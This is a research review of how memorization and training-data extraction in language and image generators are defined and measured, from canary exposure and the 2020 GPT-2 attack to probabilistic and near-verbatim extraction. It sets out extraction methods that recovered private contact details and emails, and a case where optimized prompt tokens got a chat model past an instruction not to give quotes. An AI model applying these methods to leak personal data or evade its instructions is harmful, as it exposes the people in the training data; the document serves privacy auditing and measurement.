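# Memorization and Training-Data Extraction in Generative Models: Definitions and Measurement

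## Up to 2022: the first definitions of memorization in language models

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images or other media after training on large collections of existing works, and sometimes they output copies of those works. A language model, for example, may continue the opening of a news report, a software licence or a stranger's contact details exactly as the original did. Researchers call it memorization when a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode a specific training example and not only general patterns. Extraction means deliberately prompting a model to output a memorized example, and regurgitation means the output itself, whether or not the user wanted it.

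An identical passage does not prove memorization, however. A model that counts from 1 to 100 may have learned how counting works, whereas one that outputs a private phone number has almost certainly stored it, because nothing else would lead it to those digits. Much text falls between these cases, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as memorization. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) surveyed the literature and found no universally accepted definition. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed four definitions that later work still builds on.

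### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these next-token probabilities:

Pr(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A passage's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives each of its tokens, so a long passage has a small probability even when every token has a high one. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

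A decoding method turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so a given prompt always produces the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the output can vary between attempts. A common variant, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens. In the example above, greedy decoding outputs the passage every time, since a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable one, while plain sampling outputs it about once in 200 attempts. Whether a model "reproduces" a passage therefore depends partly on the decoding method, so a definition based on output has to specify which method is used.

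Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to its training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a model could in principle reach the best possible training score by memorizing which token follows every prefix in its training set. The large models of the time predicted new text almost as well as their training text, and many people concluded that they memorized little. But this comparison used averages, and a model can learn general patterns from most of its training text while storing a few passages exactly.

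### Exposure: planting a secret

The earliest of the four definitions arose from concern about accidental leaks. A company that trains a text-completion feature on its users' messages does not want it to suggest one user's credit card number to another. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers test for this by planting a secret, which they called a canary, in the training data and looking for traces of it in the trained model. They made the canary from random digits or words so that nothing else in the training data could help the model predict it. If the model assigns the canary a higher probability than equally random alternatives, the difference must come from training on the canary itself.

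The canary's raw probability would be a poor measure. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the canary only with other sequences in the same format. They listed all the possible secrets from most to least probable, noted the rank of the planted one, and defined

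exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and computed the probability of the sentence with each of the 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number ranked first. The second-ranked number differed from it by a single digit, but the model rated it about 15 times less probable. Exposure is the log₂ of the number of candidates minus the log₂ of the secret's rank, so the planted number had an exposure of log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits, the maximum for a nine-digit secret. At rank 1,000 its exposure would have been about 20 bits, and a number that nobody planted has a median exposure of 1 bit. Exposure can be read as a measure of how much guessing the model's ranking saves. Here, someone with the ranking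 would find the number on the first guess instead of needing half a billion blind guesses on average.

Carlini and colleagues also ran the test on Smart Compose, the Google feature that completes sentences in emails. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which was too low for their extraction methods to recover it. In their smaller experiments, exposure climbed early in training, well before the model began to do worse on new text, so stopping early did not prevent memorization.

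A secret can have high exposure without the model outputting it. In the nine-digit experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the planted number began with 2, so greedy decoding failed at the first step. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses exposure to study planted codes, measures actual recovery separately. Measuring exposure also requires someone who can alter the training data and list the alternatives that the secret might have been, and no such list exists for a page of a published novel. A developer can use exposure to measure how readily a training procedure memorizes random secrets, but not to determine directly which real documents a finished model has stored.

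### Counterfactual memorization: training without the example

For real documents, the most direct way to separate storage from prediction is to remove the document and train again. If the model predicts the document just as well without having seen it, there was nothing to memorize. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, applied this idea to image classifiers, which sometimes fit a wrong or unusual label that they could not have inferred from the other images. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried it over to text. For a training example x,

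mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Performance here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. If models trained with a document get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 30%, the document scores 0.6. Among the news articles that Zhang and colleagues tested, an old report in all capital letters scored 0.65, and one of many nearly identical notices about stock options scored 0.04.

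The definition distinguishes storage from prediction more clearly than any other of the period, but applying it to a large model takes more computation than almost anyone has. Training is partly random, so comparing a single model trained with an example to a single model trained without it gives too noisy a result. Feldman and Zhang calculated that testing every example separately in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. They avoided most of these runs by training each model on a random subset of the data, so that they could use the same models to test every example. They still needed 2,000 models for one dataset and 4,000 for each of two others. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train 400 language models per dataset, which was feasible because the models had only about 112 million parameters (the individual weights), less than a tenth as many as the largest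 version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019.

Duplicates also limit counterfactual memorization as a measure, and more computing power would not remove this limit. Among articles with near-duplicates in the training set, Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Removing one copy changes little if the others stay in. The researchers wanted this effect because they meant to filter out common phrases and templates and keep only rare text. But a widely copied licence or speech can score near zero even when the model reproduces it word for word, which makes the score misleading for anyone concerned with what the model outputs.

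### The 2020 attack on GPT-2

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues studied what comes out of a trained model. They took the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, and tried to recover pages from it without access to the training set. They did not plant text in the training data or retrain the model.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens from GPT-2 with each of three methods. The first started from an empty prompt. The second did too, but made the early tokens more random for greater variety. The third started from 5 to 10 tokens of separately collected web pages. The attackers then had to guess which samples were memorized. Picking the samples to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability worked badly, because models also assign high probability to repetitive text, such as "I love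 you" over and over. So they looked for samples that were probable under GPT-2 but improbable by another measure. For some rankings, that measure was the probability under a smaller GPT-2 model, which had less capacity to memorize. Another ranking used zlib, a file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so a sample that had high probability under GPT-2 but that zlib could not shrink much was suspected of being memorized.

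Carlini and colleagues combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, which gave 18 configurations. They took 100 highly ranked samples from each, 1,800 in all, and searched the web for matches, and OpenAI checked the samples against the original training data. They found 604 distinct memorized examples, about a third of the candidates. The best configuration used prompts from web pages and ranking by zlib, and 67 of its 100 samples were memorized. When samples were generated from an empty prompt and ranked by GPT-2's own probabilities alone, 9 of the 100 were memorized.

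Much of the extracted text was news headlines, log files and licence texts, but 32 examples contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One extracted sequence was a string of 87 random-looking characters that occurred in a single training document. The attackers also extended one snippet of source code to 1,450 lines. These results do not give a rate of memorization, because the researchers examined only 1,800 of 600,000 samples and chose them because they looked suspicious. The attack showed that a model with no obvious sign of overfitting (a large gap between its performance on training text and on new text) could still contain long exact copies of its training text.

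Carlini and colleagues called a string extractable if some prompt exists for which the string is the model's most likely continuation. They called it k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most k training documents. The term comes from "eidetic memory", the ability to recall something after seeing it once, and memorization is more worrying when k is smaller. Because k counts documents, not occurrences, the 87-character string that appeared ten times on a single page counts as k = 1.

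The condition "some prompt exists" is too broad, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Many models will repeat a sentence if the prompt asks them to. Under this definition, every string is then extractable, and every sentence that occurs in just one training document is memorized in the strongest sense. Banning the word "repeat" does not help, since a prompt could ask the model to put the sentence in lower case instead. The paper used short prompts, which have no room for the answer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a workaround. It asked a recent model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and the model succeeded equally often on both. For this reason, newer tests also run the same procedure on text that the model never saw.

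Short prompts also missed memorized text. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of π, but "pi is 3.14159" produced 799. Likewise, GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorized passages that the attackers had found with prompts from the web when given the same few opening tokens, but it reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt contained the full text leading up to them. Researchers with the training set have this preceding text, which an attacker usually lacks.

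### The prefix test of 2022

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split passages from the training set into a prefix and a suffix. They gave the model the prefix, let it continue by greedy decoding, and counted a passage as memorized only if the next 50 tokens (about 25 words on average in their data) matched the true suffix exactly. They called such a suffix "extractable with k tokens of context", where k is the length of the prefix. Since 2023, researchers have called this discoverable memorization and used "extractable" for what an attacker can recover without the training set.

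The test takes little enough computation to use on large models, because it requires only one output per passage, while counterfactual memorization requires hundreds of trained models. It also works on ordinary text, whereas exposure requires planted secrets. In most cases it closes the "repeat this sentence" loophole, because the tester can't choose the prompt, which must be the text that preceded the suffix in the training data.

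Carlini and colleagues applied the test to the GPT-Neo family, four models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (the largest is known as GPT-J), all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Testing the whole collection would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they drew two types of sample. A uniform sample represents the collection as it is. A weighted sample has a much higher proportion of long and heavily duplicated passages, to make the effect of duplication visible. Percentages from the weighted sample therefore show how memorization varies, but not what share of the Pile a model has memorized.

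On the weighted sample, passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile were rarely reproduced, and the share reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. On a different web collection, a model trained after deduplication reproduced 1.2% of the passages that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the original collection. Deduplication did not help with passages that had occurred more than about 100 times, probably because the filter had missed some of the copies. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) confirm the effect of repetition in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, but find no fixed number of copies at which it begins. They fine-tuned four small models on email addresses and phone numbers. Two models reproduced most of the addresses and numbers that they had been trained on 10 times.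 A third did so only at 50 repetitions, and the fourth reproduced just under half even then.

Models also reproduced more memorized text when given longer prompts. GPT-J completed 33% of the weighted sample correctly with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Any figure for how much a model has memorized therefore depends on how much of the original text the tester supplies. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect of prefix length in three newer models. It also tested the effect of putting other documents in front of the prefix, as a search-assisted chatbot would. With these documents added, the models stopped reproducing some borderline passages and started reproducing others, but they still reproduced a core of strongly memorized ones.

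Requiring an exact match with the true suffix misses some copying. For passages with 100 copies in the Pile, 15.8% of the outputs matched the true suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training set together with their prompts. The model had often reproduced a different document with the same opening.

Model size had the clearest effect within the GPT-Neo family, where a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of the weighted sample that a model completed by 19 percentage points. This rate does not apply to other models. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated collection that only partly overlapped with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter version completed a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did.

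Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so the increase with size could have come from better prediction rather than more memorization. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the weighted sample, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its share did not grow with model size as GPT-Neo's did. Most of its correct completions were number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. On the uniform sample, GPT-J completed about 7% of the longest passages and GPT-2 about 2%. From results like these, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2.

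The comparison with GPT-2 is good evidence that the GPT-Neo models had memorized a good deal of text, but much weaker evidence about any one passage. GPT-2's 6% roughly estimates how many of the matches are ordinary prediction, but doesn't show which ones. It could be too low because GPT-2 may have seen less writing of some types, or too high because GPT-2 may have memorized some of the passages from the web pages it was trained on.

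## 2023: image models, chatbots and the GenLaw report

Researchers can test for copied text by looking for exact token matches. Exact matching does not work for images, because saving a photograph in another file format slightly changes many of its pixel values without a visible difference. Researchers who study memorization in image models therefore have to measure the distance between two images and decide how small it must be for one to count as a copy of the other.

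### Copies within a distance

Most image generators that became popular in 2022 are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to training images and train the model to predict that noise, so it can turn a noisy picture into a cleaner one. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt normally gives a different picture each time.

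Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, called a training image x extractable if an efficient procedure that does not receive x as input can get the model to produce an image x̂ for which

ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ

Here ℓ is a measure of distance and δ is the chosen threshold. For most of their tests they used the root-mean-square difference between pixel values,

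ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where d is the number of pixel values in each image. The distance is 0 for identical images and at most 1. They set δ at 0.15 for their main count. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG file moves it by about 0.02. Because the procedure does not receive x, the definition avoids the "repeat this sentence" loophole in the 2020 definition for text.

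They applied the definition to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a version of the openly released model at issue in Getty Images' lawsuit in London. Its developers had trained it on 160 million captioned images. Models are far more likely to memorize images that appear many times in the training data, so the researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorized image and compared the output with the training set. Plain grey backgrounds made some unrelated pictures seem close, so to find near-identical pictures, the researchers divided each one into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles.

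This procedure found 94 training images within the threshold of 0.15. The researchers also inspected the top 1,000 candidates by eye, which raised the total to 109 because some obvious copies lay outside the threshold. More than half of the extracted images were photographs of a recognizable person, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted reuse. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although the search favoured such images from the start.

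In Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, the same procedure found 23 memorized images among the 1,000 most duplicated. This rate cannot be compared directly with Stable Diffusion's much lower one, because the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list of duplicated images. A second test, on the images least like anything else in the training data, gives better evidence of a difference. The researchers extracted 3 of the 500 they tried from Imagen, all three of which occurred only once in its training set, and none of the 10,000 they tried from Stable Diffusion.

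### How the threshold changes the count

A single threshold does not suit every collection of images. Carlini and colleagues also trained 16 small diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and generated about a million pictures. Even with a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the apparent copies were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images. The researchers therefore divided each picture's distance to its nearest training image by half its average distance to the 50 nearest. This ruled out a picture of a sky that lay 0.06 from its nearest training image but just as close to many others. They still counted a picture that lay 0.07 from its nearest training image, because it was more than 0.2 from almost all the rest. With this relative measure they found 1,280 memorized images, 2.5% of the collection.

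A pixel threshold also excludes many outputs that a viewer would find familiar. Stable Diffusion can produce a recognizable photograph of Barack Obama at a distance of more than 0.3 from every training image, and Carlini and colleagues did not count it as memorized. Imitating an artist's style does not count under this test either, because the test compares an output with specific training images, and a new picture in a painter's style may be far from all of that painter's works.

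Much copying is partial, falling between a near-identical copy and a shared style. *SolidMark* (2025) distinguishes pixel-level memorization, where almost the whole image matches, from reconstructive memorization, where the model reproduces particular objects or people from a training image in an otherwise different picture. It notes that neither has a precise mathematical definition. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, described a related case, "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces most of a training image but varies one part. For example, online shops often show different artworks on the wall of the same photographed room, and simple matching can miss a copy of the room because the artwork differs. Webster found such copies even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized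 Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found a template that Stable Diffusion 3.5, a later version, no longer reproduced in full, although it still generated a person in the same pose.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, measured how much these choices matter. They tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 1,826 prompts known to trigger 61 training images that earlier researchers had identified as memorized. Of the 1,826 outputs, 39 were pixel-level copies, and these reproduced 5 of the 61 images. Most copying preserved an image's layout but not its exact pixels. To detect it, they scored each output's similarity to the original with a neural network built to recognize copied images. A common rule, which counts an image as memorized if any of its outputs scores above 0.5, flagged 39 of the 61 images.

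That rule comes with no known error rate. To obtain one, Majhi and Bagchi took 300 training images that the model had not memorized, generated 12 pictures from each caption, and scored them against their own originals in the same way. They then gave each of the 61 images a p-value:

p = (1 + number of control images that score at least as high) / (1 + number of control images)

After a standard correction for testing many images at once, they could certify 36 of the 61 as memorized while expecting at most 5% of the certified images to be false positives. This count used the median score of each image's outputs. When they used the highest score instead, which also detects images that the model copies only occasionally, the count rose to about 46. The count for the same model and the same 61 images thus ranged from 5 to about 46.

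The control images have to go through the same procedure as the suspected ones. When Majhi and Bagchi instead tested whether outputs resembled their own original more than they resembled random images, the test wrongly declared 596 of 2,365 control images memorized, because a caption describes its image and so produces a similar output even without memorization. The choice of test also affects how well a countermeasure seems to work. Adding random tokens to the prompts cut the number of images flagged by the 0.5 rule from 39 to 22, and the number certified by the median-based audit from 36 to 11.

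A test can also miss copied images if the originals are not in its reference set. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) detected no credible replication in 2,500 outputs from each of the image models it examined, but it compared them with only 2,500 human-made images, so it could not have detected copies of any other training image.

Researchers have since applied diffusion to text. Diffusion language models do not generate text from left to right, so Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the prefix test in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They hid tokens anywhere in a training passage and checked whether the model restored them exactly.

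### Extractable and discoverable memorization

The 2020 attack and the 2022 prefix test gave very different impressions of how much text ordinary language models had memorized. The attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, whereas prefix tests found that many models could complete roughly 1% of theirs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, gave the two quantities separate names. A passage is discoverably memorized if the model produces it when given the training text that precedes it. It is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. In 2026, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave "extractable" a new meaning.

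The gap had two possible explanations. Training prefixes might draw out far more text than any prompt an outsider could write, or outsiders' attacks might already produce plenty of training data that nobody had recognized, since the GPT-2 attackers had checked only 1,800 samples, largely by hand. To find out, Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on nine models with public training sets. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and automatically searched its training set for the output, using a sorted index for fast string lookups.

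They counted an output as extracted if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training set, leaving out repetitive text such as lists of numbers. They chose this length by looking at news articles written after the training sets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no run of more than 25 tokens with the older text, and they doubled this figure to be safe. One billion tokens of output from each model contained about 365,000 to 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences from its training data, while the 2020 attack had found about 600 examples. Most of the difference therefore came from the difficulty of recognizing training data in the output.

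For GPT-J, the largest model in the GPT-Neo family, Nasr and colleagues could compare the two kinds of memorization directly, because the 2022 researchers had published their results for individual sequences:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Extractable** | 1,799 | 618 |
| **Not extractable** | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The prefix test had found 5,010 of these sequences, and simple sampling recovered 1,799 of them, or about 36%. Sampling also produced 618 that the prefix test had missed, 11% of all the sequences either method found. Nasr and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding caused the misses. Greedy decoding fails to produce a sequence if any token of the true suffix is not the most probable one at its position, even when repeated sampling would probably produce the whole suffix. They described discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what an attacker can extract,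 but the 618 sequences show that it is not a strict one.

The prefix test succeeded on 30% of the sequences in the table, far more than the roughly 1% it finds in ordinary training text, so the table does not give a rate for GPT-J's training data as a whole. An attacker might still be able to extract the 3,211 sequences in the lower left, because the number of distinct memorized sequences was still growing almost in proportion to the output after Nasr and colleagues had generated several hundred billion tokens.

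The amount of sampling can change which of two models seems to have memorized more. GPT-J produced about 591,000 distinct memorized sequences in its first billion tokens, while Pythia 1.4B, a much smaller model trained on the same collection, produced about 811,000. But Pythia began repeating sequences sooner, and GPT-J overtook it with more sampling. A statistical estimate based on GPT-J's first billion tokens put its total at 3.6 million sequences or more. The researchers found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much output.

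Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search it. Nasr and colleagues instead combined four large public collections into nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched that. A long, varied passage is very unlikely to appear in both this text and a model's output by coincidence, so they treated such matches as training data. The method misses anything the model memorized from other sources, so its count is a lower bound. It can also distort comparisons between models, because some training sets overlap more with the public collections than others. Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many distinct matches as the similarly sized Falcon 7B, a difference that the researchers thought too large for overlap alone to explain. The same kind of search showed that ChatGPT, a deployed chatbot, also emitted passages of its training data.

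### The GenLaw report

In July 2023, computer scientists and legal scholars met in Honolulu for the first Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw). Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) summarized the discussions in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*. They covered memorization partly under the vocabulary that the two professions need to share and partly under evaluation metrics in a list of research topics, rather than as one formal problem.

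The GenLaw report's glossary calls a training example "memorized" if information about it can be found inside the model by any means. The example is "extracted" if someone can prompt the model to output an exact or almost exact copy, and "regurgitated" if an output looks very similar or almost identical to it, whether or not the user intended this. The main text uses "memorization" and "regurgitation" roughly interchangeably. A footnote adds that some people reserve "memorization" for a model that contains a perfect copy, even if it never outputs one. A lawyer could therefore use the word for what a model contains while an engineer uses it for what the model outputs.

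The everyday meaning of "memorize" causes further confusion. The workshop's participants had met people who spoke of image models "memorizing" an artist's style, a use the technical definitions do not cover. The word also suggests intent, as when an actor memorizes a script, but developers do not treat the examples a model ends up memorizing any differently from the rest.

Cooper and colleagues observed that researchers define memorization differently for different purposes, and that a definition for image models will differ greatly from one for text or code. They also noted that the amount of memorization measured in a model depends on the available extraction techniques, so the measurement changes as those techniques improve.

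The weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4, for example, have not changed since 2022, but attacks on the model have improved. Within months of the first attack, Webster matched its results with several orders of magnitude less computation. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, later recovered memorized images that ordinary sampling rarely reaches, without using captions or the training set. A low count of extracted images can mean either that a model has memorized little or that the method was weak. So, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues, a failed extraction does not show that memorization is absent, although a successful one is evidence of it.

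### Memorization in ordinary use

Extraction studies measure what training data a model can output when someone tries to obtain it, not how often other users receive it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, call the first capability and the second propensity, and measured both on the same models.

They used three models with fully public training data. Comma, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text, and they checked it against both Common Pile and the collection used for the further training. OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, comes from a different developer and was trained on Dolma 3, a much larger collection. For each of the four pairings of model and collection, they sampled 10,000 outputs of up to 256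 tokens in each of five settings and searched the entire collection for matches. They removed any everyday or subject-related sentence that occurred in the training data, so that none could accidentally act as a training prefix.

The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, as a range over the four pairings. It omits the fifth setting, in which the model received one common word.

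| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence close in subject to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The models reproduced long passages far less often when prompted with ordinary sentences than with training prefixes. But repeated use raises the chance of seeing one. When Barmina and colleagues sampled ten outputs for each prompt, between 3.3% and 7.2% of the ordinary sentences led to a long reproduced passage at least once.

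The results without a prompt are more surprising, since three of the four pairings did at least as well as with training prefixes. OLMo 3 had the highest rate, 41.4%. The lowest, 1.9%, came from comparing DFM Decoder with Common Pile, and it is low mainly because that model wrote mostly Danish when left to itself. To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues defined a propensity score:

propensity score = rate without training prefixes / (rate without + rate with training prefixes)

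A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For long matches, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 with ordinary sentences, while OLMo 3 reached 0.82 with no prompt. The score does not measure how much a model reproduces, because two low rates can give the same score as two high ones.

Much of the reproduced text was heavily duplicated. When the models had no prompt, about half of the long matches that the researchers inspected from Comma were licences and code, and 72 of the 100 from OLMo 3 were coding exercises and other code. In Common Pile, the first 50 tokens of a matched passage typically occurred between 10 and 149 times, depending on the setting. Duplication does not explain every match, because 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt contained a passage that occurred only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% of its outputs from training prefixes.

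Barmina and colleagues also found that the prefix test misses most of the copying that training prefixes cause. Only 1.0–2.2% of the outputs continued the prompted document correctly for 50 tokens, and most of the long matches came from other documents.

The rates for everyday and subject-related sentences come closest to ordinary use, but they are not estimates for a chatbot. All three models are base models, without the additional training that turns a model into an assistant, and that training could raise or lower the rates. The study also did not test requests that name a work or its author without quoting the work, which real users make.

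## 2024 to 2026: measuring by probability and ruling out prediction

The prefix test gives a yes-or-no result from a single greedy attempt, and one token can decide that result. Suppose a model gives all but one token of a 50-token passage a probability close to 1, but gives the remaining token 0.45 and a different token at that position 0.5. Greedy decoding never outputs the passage, but sampling outputs it in about 45% of attempts.

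### Counting attempts

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found a real case of this in Pythia 12B, a model trained on the Pile. Every token of the true suffix was the most probable next token except the 37th, which was the second most probable. Greedy decoding therefore fails to produce the suffix, but top-k sampling with k = 40 produces it exactly 16.2% of the time.

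Nobody has to sample to find that figure. A researcher can feed the model the whole passage, read off the probability it gives each true token of the suffix, and multiply them. This takes about as much computation as one greedy attempt and gives q, the probability that a single attempt reproduces the suffix. An attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

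Pr(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this probability is at least p. Solving for n gives the number of attempts required:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If q = 0.01, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage. For the Pythia passage, it takes 17. The researchers did not recommend particular values of n and p, because a developer might accept a much higher risk for stock phrases than for phone numbers.

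They tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With enough attempts, top-40 sampling could reproduce up to 9.04% with the smaller model and 16.07% with the larger. The greedy rate can also overstate what users see. If a passage counts only when it is 99.9% certain to appear, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 169 attempts per passage to match its greedy rate. The choice of measure also changed how models ranked. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under sampling at every number of attempts.

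The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to produce a passage it never memorized. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same measurement on 10,000 spam emails that Pythia 2.8B had not been trained on. With 500,000 attempts per passage, 0.3% of the spam passages had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. This gap is strong evidence of memorization in the Enron sample as a whole. But spam may be easier or harder to predict than office email, and the comparison did not set a probability above which an individual passage counts as memorized.

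### Near-verbatim copies

Exact matching also misses copies with trivial changes. Llama 2 70B has a 78% chance of continuing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* almost verbatim, with differences such as the spacing around a dash, but the passage fails an exact-match test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all continuations within five token edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

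There are far too many such continuations to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token sequences lie within two replacements of a given suffix. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead used a form of beam search. At each step, the algorithm extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other close copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

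The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, reproduced under each rule.

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy decoding** | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| **Probability of at least 0.001** | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates for the same model and the same passages thus differ by a factor of four depending on the rule. On Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, rates stayed close to zero under all four rules, so the higher rates under the looser rules were not simply due to predictable text.

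### The dispute over what reproduction proves

While these methods found more copying, other researchers questioned whether reproducing a text shows that a model memorized it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed comparing the length of the text with the length of the shortest prompt that produces it:

adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it

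"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" (2024) divides the length of a training text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it, both in tokens. It counts the text as memorized if this ratio exceeds 1, on the reasoning that whatever the prompt does not supply must come from the weights. An algorithm searches for the prompt, which can be gibberish. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them to make the text more probable. If the model then outputs the text exactly, the algorithm tries a shorter prompt, and if not, it tries a longer one.

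A developer cannot easily hide memorization from this test. When the researchers instructed a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotes, it refused a request for one, but adding a few optimized tokens to the request still produced the quote. They also reported that text published after a model's training did not compress. They acknowledged that a prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" gets a very high ratio without memorization, but set such cases aside because they were concerned with creative works.

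Cooper and colleagues, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), found a counterexample that involves no counting. With a 14-token prompt, they got Llama 2 13B to produce the 17 tokens of Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But with a 22-token prompt, they also got it to produce a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The Brunson prompt contained several words of the remark, and the ratio does not account for this overlap.

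The counterexample has two weaknesses. Its ratio is only 1.05, so a slightly stricter threshold would exclude it, and Schwarzschild and colleagues had allowed for other thresholds. Cooper and colleagues also relaxed the condition for success, because prompts that the published code marked as successful often failed to produce the text under greedy decoding. They required an average probability of 0.9 per token, which gives a 23-token text about a 9% chance of appearing whole. But the Gretzky quote passed under the same relaxed condition with a ratio of 1.21, so passing at a threshold of 1 does not by itself distinguish a stored quote from a new one.

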